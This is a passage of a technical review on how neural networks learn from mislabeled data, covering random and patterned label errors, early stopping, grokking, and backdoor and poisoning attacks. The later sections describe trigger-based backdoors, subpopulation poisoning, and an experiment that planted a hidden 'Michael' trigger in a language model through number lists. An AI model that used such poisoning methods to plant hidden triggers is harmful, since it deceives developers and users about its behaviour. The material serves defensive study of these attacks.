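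The harm from random labels also depends on which images get them. Random labels on CIFAR-100 images reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy about half as much as random labels on CIFAR-10's own images, and random labels on pure pixel noise did not reduce it. Similarly, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that random labels on automobiles did little harm to a classifier of cats and dogs.

### Flipping labels in a fixed dataset

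Most label-noise experiments replace labels in a dataset of fixed size, which both adds wrong labels and removes correct ones. For symmetric noise over K classes, n examples at noise rate ε are equivalent to n(1 − εK/(K − 1)) clean examples, with random labels on the rest. Flipping 89.1% of the labels in MNIST's 60,000 training images therefore leaves the equivalent of about 600 clean examples, whereas the diluted set with the same noise rate had 60,000. The convolutional network needed 10,000 clean examples with only 50 noisy labels per clean one, so 600 would be far too few.

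At a noise rate of 80%, the 60,000 images are equivalent to about 6,700 clean ones plus eight randomly labeled ones for each. The thresholds of Rolnick and colleagues suggest that this is more than enough for 90% accuracy, but the network of Baygorrea and Gomes peaked at 86.3%. Their network was plain, and plain networks were also less robust than convolutional ones in the dilution tests, so the thresholds don't carry over from one design to another.

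### Less to exploit near the limit

In the two-cluster example with a fixed kernel, more label noise shortens the early phase in which the network classifies the flipped points correctly. The network still learns each cluster's average label by time 0.01, but it starts to give the flipped points the wrong sign at time 100 ln(2 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. That time falls from 47 at 20% noise to 18 at 40% and 2 at 49%. Between the two times, the size of the network's output is only 1 − 2ε, or 0.02 at 49% noise. If each cluster had 500 labels, each with a 49% chance of being flipped, about a third of the clusters would have a wrong majority by chance, and the network would learn the wrong answer for them from the start.

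In the digit experiments, accuracy peaked earlier and lower as the noise rose from 20% to 80%, although memorization began at about the same epoch. More noise also leaves less time for methods that sort examples by their loss. Baygorrea and Gomes measured how often a randomly chosen mislabeled image had a higher average loss than a randomly chosen correctly labeled one, which would happen half the time by chance.

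| Noise rate | Loss averaged over 10 epochs | Over 25 epochs | Over 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 60% | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.934 |
| 80% | 0.977 | 0.846 | 0.722 |

At 20% noise, detection of wrong labels could start after 50 epochs and still find nearly all of them. At 80%, detection works well only in the first few epochs, while the network is still learning to recognize the classes.

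### Learning features without the labels

Recent work at noise rates of 80% or more avoids this shortage of time by learning the features before training on any labels. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) first trained an 18-layer network on the CIFAR-10 images alone, using a method that teaches it to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image and different features for different images. They then trained it on the noisy labels for ten epochs. At 80% symmetric noise it reached 57.2% accuracy, against 27.3% for the same network without pre-training and 33.7% for one that started from ImageNet weights. On CIFAR-100, a similar label-free method raised accuracy from 9.7% to 30.9%.

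The low starting figures partly reflect the short training. Liu, Zhu and colleagues reached 68.3% on CIFAR-10 at the same noise rate without pre-training, by giving each example its own variable to absorb a wrong label. Still, the gain from pre-training suggests that the difficulty lies in learning which images belong together. With 80% noise, about 1,000 of the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class have the true label and about 444 have each wrong one, a lead too large for chance to overturn. But a new network has to learn the grouping from labels that are mostly wrong, and pre-training does much of this beforehand.

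Freezing the features helps further, because the few parameters left to train cannot memorize much. When Zhu and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on frozen features, its accuracy stayed almost flat as symmetric noise increased, while a 50-layer network trained from scratch got steadily worse. *LiLAW* (2025) also starts from a pre-trained model, and it learns how much weight to give easy and hard examples. On a version of CIFAR-100 with 90% of the labels corrupted, it reached 53.0% accuracy, 2.7 points more than without the weighting. With a hundred classes, the true label is still about eleven times as common as any wrong one at that noise rate, but with ten classes the labels would carry no information.

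## What happens when the wrong labels follow a pattern?

When wrong labels follow a pattern, a network can learn the pattern almost as soon as it learns the true classes, and early stopping then doesn't prevent the error. The loss in accuracy depends on which inputs have the wrong labels. Search engines often return pictures that belong to none of the classes, and these do less harm than randomly flipped labels. Crowd workers and online sellers confuse one class with another, and their errors can do much more harm than random flips at the same noise rate.

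### Predictable errors

Unlike random flips, labeling mistakes by people and search engines usually have a cause that a network can often detect in the input. For example, a Honda Civic is easy to mistake for a Honda Accord when photographed from the side, but is seldom mistaken for one when photographed from the front (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2020, *Beyond Synthetic Noise*).

Search engines make a different kind of mistake. The creators of CIFAR-10 collected candidate cat pictures with search words including "mouser" and "tomcat". *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (Yilmaz and Heckel, 2020) reports that "mouser" mostly returns toy guns and product pictures from an electronics distributor, while "tomcat" returns a fighter jet, server software and a kind of insect.

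Automatic labeling rules also make predictable errors. In *Analysing the Noise Model Error for Realistic Noisy Label Data*, Hedderich, Zhu and Klakow (2021) labeled names in Estonian texts by looking up each word in lists of people, places and organizations. The lists conflict on words like "Tartu", which is both a city and a person's name, and a simple lookup misses many names because Estonian grammar changes the forms of words. The best of seven versions of the procedure found only 49% of the names. In several versions, a wrong label was more likely than the right one for some classes.

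### Wolves on snow

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photos of huskies, all labeled correctly, and 1,000 photos of wolves, half of them taken on snow. The labelers mislabel 70% of the wolves on snow as huskies and label the other wolves correctly. Across the dataset, 350 of the 2,000 labels are wrong, a noise rate of 17.5%, and 65% of the wolf photos have the right label. Of the 500 wolf photos taken on snow, however, 350 are labeled "husky" and only 150 are labeled "wolf".

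The fixed-kernel model from earlier shows what happens during training. Let the similarity be 0.99 between two wolves with the same background, 0.9 between a wolf on snow and a wolf elsewhere, and, for simplicity, 0 between wolves and huskies. The model predicts "wolf" when its output is above zero and "husky" when it is below.

| Time | Wolves elsewhere | Wolves on snow, labeled "wolf" | Wolves on snow, labeled "husky" | New wolf on snow |
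|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.005 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| 34 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.57 | −0.40 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

The network first learns what all wolves have in common and classifies every wolf correctly. This phase ends at about time 0.012, when the network has learned that wolves on snow usually have a different label. In the earlier example, with random flips at a noise rate of 20%, it lasted until about time 47. If wolves on snow had no similarity to other wolves, the network would call them huskies from the first step.

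After that, the 150 correct labels on snow are the exceptions. The network starts memorizing them at about time 34, but this doesn't help it with new photographs. Stopping between time 0.1 and time 34 would be ideal if the errors were random, but here it leaves the network wrong about every new wolf on snow. Accuracy on new photographs stays flat from time 0.1 to the end, so a researcher who measured it only after time 0.1 would see no overfitting.

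### Web images at ten noise rates

To study natural errors at known noise rates, Jiang and colleagues used Google image search to collect pictures for the classes of Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 varied classes, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models. Three to five workers checked each picture's label, giving about 800,000 judgments on 212,588 pictures. In each class, the researchers then replaced a share of the original training images with wrongly labeled web images, at ten noise rates from 0% to 80%. For comparison, they made datasets with symmetric noise at the same rates.

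They trained networks from scratch and also fine-tuned networks that had already learned ImageNet. The table shows accuracy on correctly labeled images at a noise rate of 50%. Peak accuracy is the highest value during training, and final accuracy is the value at the end.

| Dataset and starting point | Symmetric noise, peak | Symmetric noise, final | Web noise, peak | Web noise, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
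| Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuned | 80.9 | 50.5 | 80.3 | 72.9 |
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 52.9 | 36.4 | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| Stanford Cars, fine-tuned | 58.8 | 44.1 | 78.4 | 76.7 |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 14.6 | 14.0 | 70.6 | 70.3 |

With symmetric noise, accuracy usually fell far below its peak. With web noise it fell less, and on Stanford Cars it hardly fell at all. Jiang and colleagues take a large drop as a sign that the network found a good pattern before memorizing the wrong labels. They infer from the small drops that networks "may not learn patterns first" on web noise, at least when the classes are as similar as car models.

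The size of the drop in accuracy after its peak doesn't show how much the network had learned from the correct labels, because it also depends on how much harm memorization did afterward. When networks were trained from scratch on Stanford Cars, the drop was close to zero for both kinds of noise, but for different reasons. With symmetric noise, the network had learned almost nothing that it could lose. With web noise, it recognized 70% of new cars, so it had clearly learned the patterns in the correct labels, and fitting the wrong ones did little damage.

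Final accuracy was higher with web noise in all four rows, which supports the explanation that these errors do less harm. But learning the wrong pattern early would also produce a flat curve, as in the wolf example, and would lower the peak. Without noise, the same network reached 90.8% on Stanford Cars, 20 points above its peak with web noise. Part of that loss must come from having only half as many correct images, about 21 per car model. The accuracy figures don't show how much of the rest, if any, comes from errors the network learned early. Finding out requires measuring separately how fast the network fits the correct and the wrong labels.

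### Raw labels from image searches

Yilmaz and Heckel collected 426,500 pictures for the ten CIFAR-10 classes from the search results that the dataset's creators had started with, but did not have people check the labels. About half the labels were wrong. They also removed every picture that resembled one in their test set.

After about 30 epochs, an 18-layer network had fitted almost all the labels in a subset known to be correct, but only about 65% of all the training labels. If it had also fitted almost all the other correct labels, it had fitted only about 30% of the wrong ones. Networks can therefore fit correct labels first on web data too. Experts had already checked the images in the correct subset, so it may contain fewer odd pictures than the rest, and the true gap between correct and wrong labels may be somewhat smaller.

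The networks also did better than networks trained on the clean data, provided training stopped early. The 18-layer network reached 92.2% accuracy on new images, compared with 85.2% when trained on the 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, and five other designs gained 5 to 8 percentage points. The raw data had roughly four times as many correct labels as the clean set. Accuracy fell when Yilmaz and Heckel replaced clean images with the same number of raw ones, but rose when they replaced each clean image with ten raw ones.

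To compare the two kinds of error directly, they trained the network separately on 50,000 of the raw images and on the clean CIFAR-10 images with 45% of the labels flipped at random. The network fitted the raw labels much faster, and overfitting them hurt accuracy much less. Early stopping was important in both cases.

The method failed when the classes overlapped. On 100 ImageNet classes chosen to be distinct, a 50-layer network had an error rate of 10.6% when trained on 1.45 million raw pictures from Flickr, compared with 15% when trained on the clean images. After the researchers added 35 classes, some of which overlapped with the original ones, the raw data gave worse results than the clean data even with the best stopping time. Most classes still did better, but a few did extremely badly. As in the wolf example, the wrong labels followed a pattern: searches for ice lollies and ice cream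 return similar pictures, so the network often classified ice lollies as ice cream, and stopping early didn't correct this.

### Errors by crowd workers and sellers

Wei and colleagues measured how much the crowd workers' errors hurt accuracy by training networks on the workers' labels for CIFAR-10 and on labels with class-dependent noise, in which classes were confused at the same average rates but the errors fell at random within each class. They made this comparison for the majority vote of three workers, for the labels of single workers, and for a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one. They also collected one label per image for CIFAR-100. The table shows the accuracy of a 34-layer network after ordinary training.

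| Labels | Noise rate | Human errors | Same confusions, placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority vote | 9% | 87.8 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10, single worker | 17% | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of three | 40% | 77.7 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-100, single worker | 40% | 55.5 | 56.7 |

With correct labels, the CIFAR-10 network reached 92.9% accuracy. When 9% of the labels were wrong, randomly placed errors lowered accuracy by less than one point, while human errors lowered it by five. The two sets of errors differed only in which images were mislabeled. Wei and colleagues attribute the larger drop to people mislabeling misleading and ambiguous images, and found that networks memorize human errors more easily than artificial ones.

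The difference was small on CIFAR-100. Some labels counted as wrong there also describe the picture correctly. When a picture shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but many workers chose "man". For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the workers' most common label was wrong.

*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab et al., 2024) found a larger effect in text. Its dataset contains 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories from the Polish marketplace Allegro. Sellers had put 74,094 of the products, about 15%, in the wrong category, and the company's experts had determined the right one, often after a customer complained. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict the category from the title and measured its accuracy against the correct categories. Accuracy was 74.9% after training on correct labels, 72.0% with 15% symmetric noise, and 63.7% with the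 sellers' own errors. The sellers' errors lowered accuracy by about 11 points, nearly four times as much as the random ones.

The researchers also tested the model on misfiled products it had not trained on. For up to 70% of them, it predicted the same wrong category that the seller had chosen, compared with close to zero under symmetric noise. The model had learned to make the sellers' mistakes on new products, so by Feldman and Zhang's measure it had hardly memorized these labels. Sellers misfile 15% of products, so if the model repeats the mistake on 70% of those, it gets 10.5% of all products wrong. It would have misclassified some of them anyway, but these repeated mistakes are probably the main reason for its lower accuracy.

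Wrong labels did the most harm in two kinds of category. Some specialized categories, such as safety shoes, gave the model few correct examples because sellers often put those products under ankle boots, derby shoes or "other". Other categories contained many products that belonged elsewhere, such as "summer tires", where sellers put all kinds of car tires. In a substantial share of categories, more than half the products had a wrong label.

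### Why the studies disagree

Some of these studies find natural errors milder than artificial ones, and others find them worse.

| Experiment | Inputs with wrong labels | Accuracy with natural errors | Accuracy with artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Stanford Cars, fine-tuned, 50% wrong, end of training | Web pictures, often of things outside all the classes | 76.7 | 44.1 (symmetric) |
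| Wei and colleagues, CIFAR-10, worst of three, 40% wrong | Images from the ten classes that workers confused | 77.7 | 86.7 (same confusions, placed at random) |
| Rączkowska and colleagues, 15% wrong | Products that sellers put in a similar category | 63.7 | 72.0 (symmetric) |

The most important difference is probably whether the test set contains images like the mislabeled ones. The insects labeled "cat" because of the search word "tomcat" look alike, so a network can quickly learn that such insects are cats. But no image in the CIFAR-10 test set shows an insect, so this false rule rarely causes test errors. This would explain why Yilmaz and Heckel's network fitted raw web labels faster than random flips and still lost less accuracy. The false rules learned from mislabeled wolves or misfiled tires do apply to images in the test set.

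How harmful label noise looks also depends on what it is compared with. Web noise looks mild next to symmetric flips at a rate of 50%, which severely damage a network. Wei and colleagues used a less damaging comparison, in which errors with the same confusions are placed at random. These errors leave the true label in the majority for most kinds of image.

Whether patterned errors seem more harmful than symmetric noise can depend on the measure. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *NoisywikiHow*, trained language models to match 89,143 instructions from how-to articles to 158 goals, such as "losing weight". To imitate human errors, they replaced the most easily confused instructions with very similar ones from other categories and kept the old labels. At a noise rate of 40%, the best accuracy was 54.6% with the imitated errors and 55.7% with symmetric noise. At 60%, the figures were 49.8%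 and 51.5%. But when training continued for 20 epochs, accuracy declined much less with the imitated errors. A network that learns the errors early reaches a lower peak accuracy, so it has less to lose afterward.

### What the protective methods achieve

Stopping at the best epoch helped little on web noise. At 50% noise, it would have added 0.3 to 9.2 points in the four experiments by Jiang and colleagues, compared with up to 30.4 points on symmetric noise. No stopping rule can remove errors that the network has already learned by its best epoch. Finding that epoch isn't the difficulty, since the stopping rule of Yuan and colleagues came close to it on human labels too.

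Small-loss selection can make matters worse. In the wolf example at time 0.1, the squared error is about 1.9 for a wolf on snow with the right label and 0.4 for one with the wrong label, so selecting the low-loss examples would discard the 150 correct labels and keep the 350 wrong ones. Wu and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. The losses of correct and wrong examples separated clearly under symmetric noise but overlapped closely under imitated human errors. At 40% noise, Co-teaching improved accuracy by 1.3 points under symmetric noise and not at all under imitated human errors.

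Rączkowska and colleagues tested several of these methods on the product titles at a 15% noise rate. The table shows accuracy at the end of training. The artificial confusions come from the mistakes of a trained classifier, and the errors are placed at random within each category.

| Training method | Symmetric noise | Artificial confusions | Sellers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.0 | 70.8 | 63.7 |
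| ELR | 72.2 | 72.0 | 63.7 |
| Co-teaching | 72.4 | 70.6 | 63.3 |
| Dropping the highest losses in each batch | 72.6 | 65.6 | 59.1 |

ELR was the best method for each kind of class-dependent noise they tried, but none of the nine methods they tested, including ELR, improved noticeably on ordinary training when the errors came from sellers. Dropping the examples with the highest losses lowered the score by 4.6 points. The researchers suspect that this removes too many examples from small categories. The dataset has only 88 products per category on average, and many categories have far fewer.

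On the crowd workers' labels, the same families of methods work much better. On the worst of the three CIFAR-10 label sets, ELR+ reached 91.1% accuracy and DivideMix 92.6%, compared with 77.7% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, DivideMix reached 71.1%, compared with 55.5% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, plain ELR scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher with human errors than with the same confusions placed at random. Co-teaching+, a variant of Co-teaching that discards the suspicious images, gained 5.6 points on the worst CIFAR-10 labels and 2.4 on CIFAR-100.

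Two differences could explain the contrast with the product titles. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, and all three workers chose the same label for 60% of the images, so a network has many reliable examples on which to base its early predictions. ELR+ and DivideMix also use two networks and blended training images, which Rączkowska and colleagues did not combine with ELR. Neither difference would help with wolves on snow, where the early predictions themselves are wrong.

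In other evaluations, too, methods improve accuracy less when the errors follow a pattern. Jiang and colleagues' MentorMix combines small-loss selection with mixup. For networks trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet at a 50% noise rate, it raised peak accuracy by 16.3 points under symmetric noise and by 2.4 points under web noise. They conclude that web noise is less harmful than symmetric noise but harder to overcome.

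*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) shows the same contrast for robust losses, which limit how much a badly fitted example can affect training. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 58.1% accuracy and the best established robust loss reached 87.0%. With 40% class-dependent noise, ordinary training reached 73.6%, but the best established robust loss reached only 78.7%.

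Labeling medical images requires expertise, and doctors often disagree. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on seven sets of medical images. Three of the sets, two of eye photographs and one of chest X-rays, contain labeling errors from clinical practice. The methods performed substantially worse when the noise was heavy or came from clinical practice, and unequal class sizes made it harder to select correct examples. To make artificial errors more realistic, the researchers also trained a classifier on correct labels and drew each wrong label from the classes it ranked most likely after the true one. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) instead degrades the images and checks how closely the resulting labels resemble human disagreement.

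### Information from outside the labels

If the wrong label is the most common one for some kind of input, a method can't detect this from the noisy labels alone. Suppose 350 of the 500 animals on snow really were huskies that looked like wolves, and the other 150 labels were the wrong ones. The training set would be the same. To tell the two cases apart, a method needs information from outside the training set.

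A network that has already trained on correct labels may have some of this information. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned seven ImageNet networks on web noise and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on the noisy data, with a correlation of 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars. They found no such correlation when they trained the same designs from scratch. Pre-training does not always protect a network, though. The model that learned the sellers' mistakes had also pre-trained on a large amount of text, but that text would have contained little about Allegro's categories.

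The alternative is to check some labels by hand. Hedderich and colleagues studied how accurately a small set of checked examples reveals the pattern of errors. If a true class has a share M of its labels in some other class, and someone checks n examples of it, the estimate of M has an expected squared error of

M(1 − M)/n

For 100 wolves on snow, with M = 0.7, this gives a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, small enough to show that "husky" is the more common label. For 100 wolves chosen from the whole collection, M is 0.35 and the typical error is 4.8 points. Someone checking that second sample would correctly conclude that most wolves have the right label, and would miss the problem unless they looked at the photographs on snow separately.

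## Can the order be reversed, by accident or by an adversary?

The order can be reversed because gradient descent first learns whatever is easiest for the network and most consistent across examples, whether or not it is true. With ordinary photographs and random labeling errors, that is the true rule. The order reverses when the true rule gives similar examples different labels, or when the wrong labels share a feature that is easier to learn than the true classes. An attacker who chooses which examples to mislabel can also make the wrong label the majority within a small group, so the network learns it as the rule for that group.

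### When the true rule is hard to find

The clearest case is addition modulo 113, where Liu and Lu's networks fitted random wrong answers slightly before the correct ones. This happened with all four optimizers tested, and the lead was larger when fewer labels were wrong. Liu and Lu trained on half of the 12,769 possible sums and used all the training examples at every step (full-batch training).

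To explain this, they calculate how much one step helps each group. Let g_c be the sum of the gradients from the correctly labeled examples and g_n the sum from the mislabeled ones. A small step lowers each group's loss in proportion to the inner product of its own gradient with the total. Per example, this gives

s_c = ⟨g_c, g_c + g_n⟩ / n_c  and  s_n = ⟨g_n, g_c + g_n⟩ / n_n

where n_c and n_n are the sizes of the two groups. At the start of training the two gradients partly opposed each other, but both s_c and s_n were positive. Liu and Lu argue that s_n can be the larger of the two because the mislabeled group is small. That can't be the whole reason, since mislabeled photographs are usually a minority too, and networks fit them last.

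The structure of addition probably explains the rest. Since sums that share a number never share an answer, the 112 or so other training sums that overlap with 5 + 6 all slightly lower the network's score for 11. Suppose 5 + 6 is mislabeled as 40, which is the correct answer to 5 + 35 and 34 + 6. On average, one of those two sums is in the training set and raises the score for 40. If two sums that share a number have a similarity of one half in the fixed-kernel model, the initial push is about 1.00 toward a wrong label and 0.50 toward a correct one when almost all labels are correct. The push toward a correct label rises to 0.65 with 30% wrong labels and to 0.90 with 80%, which fits the finding that the wrong labels' lead shrinks as noise grows.

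Liu and Lu report the same reversal on MNIST, but their figures don't support it. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after the first epoch, which in full-batch training is a single step. It therefore got 97.1% of the digits wrong. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits, a ninth of those mistakes, or 10.8% of the digits, will match the wrong label by accident. So after one step the network was worse than chance and had not yet memorized anything. By the second epoch it matched 46.3% of the correct labels and 6.5% of the wrong ones, again close to the 6.0% expected by accident. The evidence for a reversal therefore comes from the arithmetic tasks, and Liu and Lu expect it to weaken or disappear there too when training uses small batches.

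Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, proved that a network can memorize before it learns the rule. Their data form four clusters. One class is centered at μ₁ and −μ₁, and the other at μ₂ and −μ₂, with μ₂ perpendicular to μ₁. They flip a small constant fraction of the labels. After one step of gradient descent, a two-layer network fits every training label, including the flipped ones, but does no better than guessing on new points. Some steps later, it classifies nearly all new points correctly while still fitting every flipped label.

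After the first step the network is close to a linear classifier, in which the contributions of opposite clusters cancel because μ₁ and −μ₁ have the same label. This leaves the random part unique to each example. The data have so many dimensions that these parts are almost at right angles, and they are enough to fit any labels. The clustered-data guarantee of Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak doesn't apply because it requires tight clusters. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier work on the same kind of data found the usual order when the cluster centers were farther from the origin.

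### Finding the rule after memorizing

On arithmetic tasks, networks often discover the rule long after they have fitted the training set, a delay known as grokking. The rule they find has a recognizable form. For a hidden unit, plot the weight attached to each number from 0 to 112, and the result is a wave. A unit with frequency ω responds to the inputs a and b with

cos(2πωa/113 + φ₁) + cos(2πωb/113 + φ₂)

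If the unit squares this, the result contains the product of the two cosines, which includes the term cos(2πω(a + b)/113 + φ₁ + φ₂). This term depends only on the sum a + b and repeats every 113, as the remainder does. The unit's output weights form a matching wave over the possible answers. The waves from many frequencies reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel at the others.

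The memorized wrong labels don't have this form, so Liu and Lu could remove most of them. For each hidden unit, they found the strongest frequency in its output weights and deleted all other frequencies from its input and output weights. With 80% of the training labels wrong, memorization had badly distorted the original network's answers, but the filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy, so the original network had learned the rule. The deleted parts, run as a separate network, still reproduced most of the wrong labels and did poorly on new sums.

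A cruder filter also worked on a Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer reduced its accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%. But this kind of filtering requires knowing the form of the true rule in advance. When Liu and Lu instead kept the hidden units that scored highest on a general measure of strength, the improvement was much smaller.

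In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) had found a cleaner separation in networks whose units square their input. They trained on half of the sums in addition modulo 97, with 35% of the labels redrawn at random. The network fitted all the training labels and reached almost 100% test accuracy. Removing hidden units one at a time, starting with the least wave-like, made the network lose the wrong labels and keep the rule. Starting with the most wave-like had the opposite effect.

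Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, made this separation unnecessary. With enough of it, test accuracy was 100% and training accuracy settled near 65%, because the network gave the true answer even for the sums with wrong labels. The network first reached high accuracy on both the training and test sums, then stopped reproducing the wrong labels. Early stopping would be harmful here because it would save a network that has memorized its labels but not yet found the rule. Weight decay can also be too strong. At the highest setting, the network learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank toward zero.

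### When the wrong labels are easier than the right ones

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some of the training images and usually labels them all as one target class. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns any image with the trigger to the target class. The trigger often looks the same in every image, while the objects in a real class, such as cats, differ in pose, color and background. The link between the trigger and the target class is therefore easier to learn than the features that identify a cat.

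Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, using nine attacks on CIFAR-10 that each affected 10% of the training images. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on triggered images than on clean ones, and in six the loss on triggered images was almost zero after two epochs. It fell faster for more successful attacks. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of many attacks and defenses, confirms the pattern in most cases. The exceptions involve BadNets, one of the simplest attacks, where the loss on triggered images was sometimes no lower than on clean ones.

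This speed defeats methods that rely on early learning. Stopping at the best epoch is too late if the network has learned the trigger in the first two epochs. Small-loss selection would keep the triggered images and drop some of the difficult clean ones.

Li, Koren and colleagues instead treat a very low early loss as a warning sign. Their defense has three stages:

1. For 20 epochs, train with a floor under the loss. Whenever an example's loss drops below 0.5, reverse the direction of its update so that the loss goes back up. At the end, set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
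2. Train normally on the full dataset for 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
3. For 20 more epochs, raise the loss on the examples set aside, so that the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class.

Without the floor, many clean images also have a low loss by epoch 20. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, only 26% of the images set aside without the floor contained the trigger, compared with 100% with it.

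The defense has to unlearn the trigger because removing the suspicious images isn't enough. If 5,000 of 50,000 images carry a trigger and the defense finds 500, 4,500 remain. When Li, Koren and colleagues retrained a network from scratch without the 500, the attack still succeeded every time. Their method reduced the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%, and accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly, from 83.6% to 84.8%.

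The defense does worse when the trigger blends into the picture or varies from image to image. Three such attacks still succeeded 16% to 30% of the time. When 70% of the training images carried a trigger, the defense stopped BadNets but let two other attacks succeed more than 60% of the time. An attacker could also try to keep the loss on triggered images high. Li, Koren and colleagues knew of no way to do this without control over the training, but they did not rule it out.

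### Why clean data may not dilute a planted pattern

Adding correctly labeled examples usually weakens the effect of random label noise, but it can strengthen a planted pattern. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, took a small network that already recognized handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7". The training set also contained 2,000 correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They then put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

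| Correctly labeled images added | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s classified as 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 9,000 images of 0 to 4 without the patch | 60.5% |
| 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

The network classified patched images of the digits 0 to 4 as 7 in almost every case, with or without the added clean images. The clean images therefore spread the backdoor to other digits but didn't create it.

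The 500 poisoned images fit two explanations equally well, since "the digits 0 to 4 are now 7s" and "anything with a patch is a 7" predict the same labels. Clean images of 0 to 4 contradict the first explanation and leave the second. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a regression model in which the strength of the backdoor on new inputs is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists fitting the poisoned labels through the task and through the trigger, respectively, with c much larger than a. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 clean examples of the same kind (q = 1), and 0.76 with 100,000. If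 the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03 however many there are.

Experiments with a small language model, Qwen3-8B, followed this pattern. The poison was 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, wrote for prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The extra training steps don't explain this, because training for equally long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect.

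A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data separately may therefore find nothing wrong with it. Clarke and colleagues eliminated the effect in all nine settings they tried by removing the names from all the prompts. So one possible defense is to remove features that identify where examples came from before mixing them, though the researchers have not tested this as a defense. The evidence comes from small models and data that the researchers constructed. Enough poisoned examples can also sometimes plant the pattern without any clean data, which the regression model doesn't explain.

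### When someone chooses which labels to flip

An attacker who can't alter the images can still choose which labels to change. In the most general model of adversarial label noise, the probability that a label is wrong can depend on the example in any way and take any value from 0 to 1. Only the overall noise rate is limited.

Wrong labels do much more damage when they are concentrated. In the earlier example of 1,000 points in 20 tight clusters of 50, suppose 200 labels are wrong, a noise rate of 20%. A network that learns each cluster's majority label first will classify new points by that majority.

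| Where the 200 wrong labels are | Clusters with a wrong majority | New points misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random, about 10 per cluster | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| All 50 labels in each of 4 clusters | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| 26 labels in each of 7 clusters, 18 left over | 7 of 20 | 35% |

With random errors, the chance that a given cluster has a wrong majority is less than one in 100,000. An attacker needs only 26 flips to give a cluster a wrong majority, and at a noise rate of 20% can do this to seven clusters, more than a third of the total. Early stopping doesn't help, because in those clusters the network's answer has the wrong sign from the first step, and the 24 correct labels in each are the exceptions. The theorem by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak doesn't cover this case because it limits the share of wrong labels in every cluster. Human errors on confusing images can have the same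 effect as an attack, as in the example of wolves on snow.

Concentrated errors also work against real networks. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, added poisoned examples aimed at one group of similar inputs. On CIFAR-10, 126 of them raised the error on that group to 74%, while accuracy on other images stayed about the same. In a face dataset, 29 were enough to raise the error on one group by 50%. In tests on simpler classifiers, reported in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), flipping labels became gradually less effective as the targeted group grew, and was much less effective against the whole population.

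Jagielski and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, no defense can protect models that decide based on nearby examples, such as nearest-neighbor classifiers. They also tested four existing defenses against these attacks and found that all had limitations. One of them repeatedly removes the examples with the highest loss, which are the correctly labeled ones in a cluster where most labels are wrong.

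### What a guarantee can still promise

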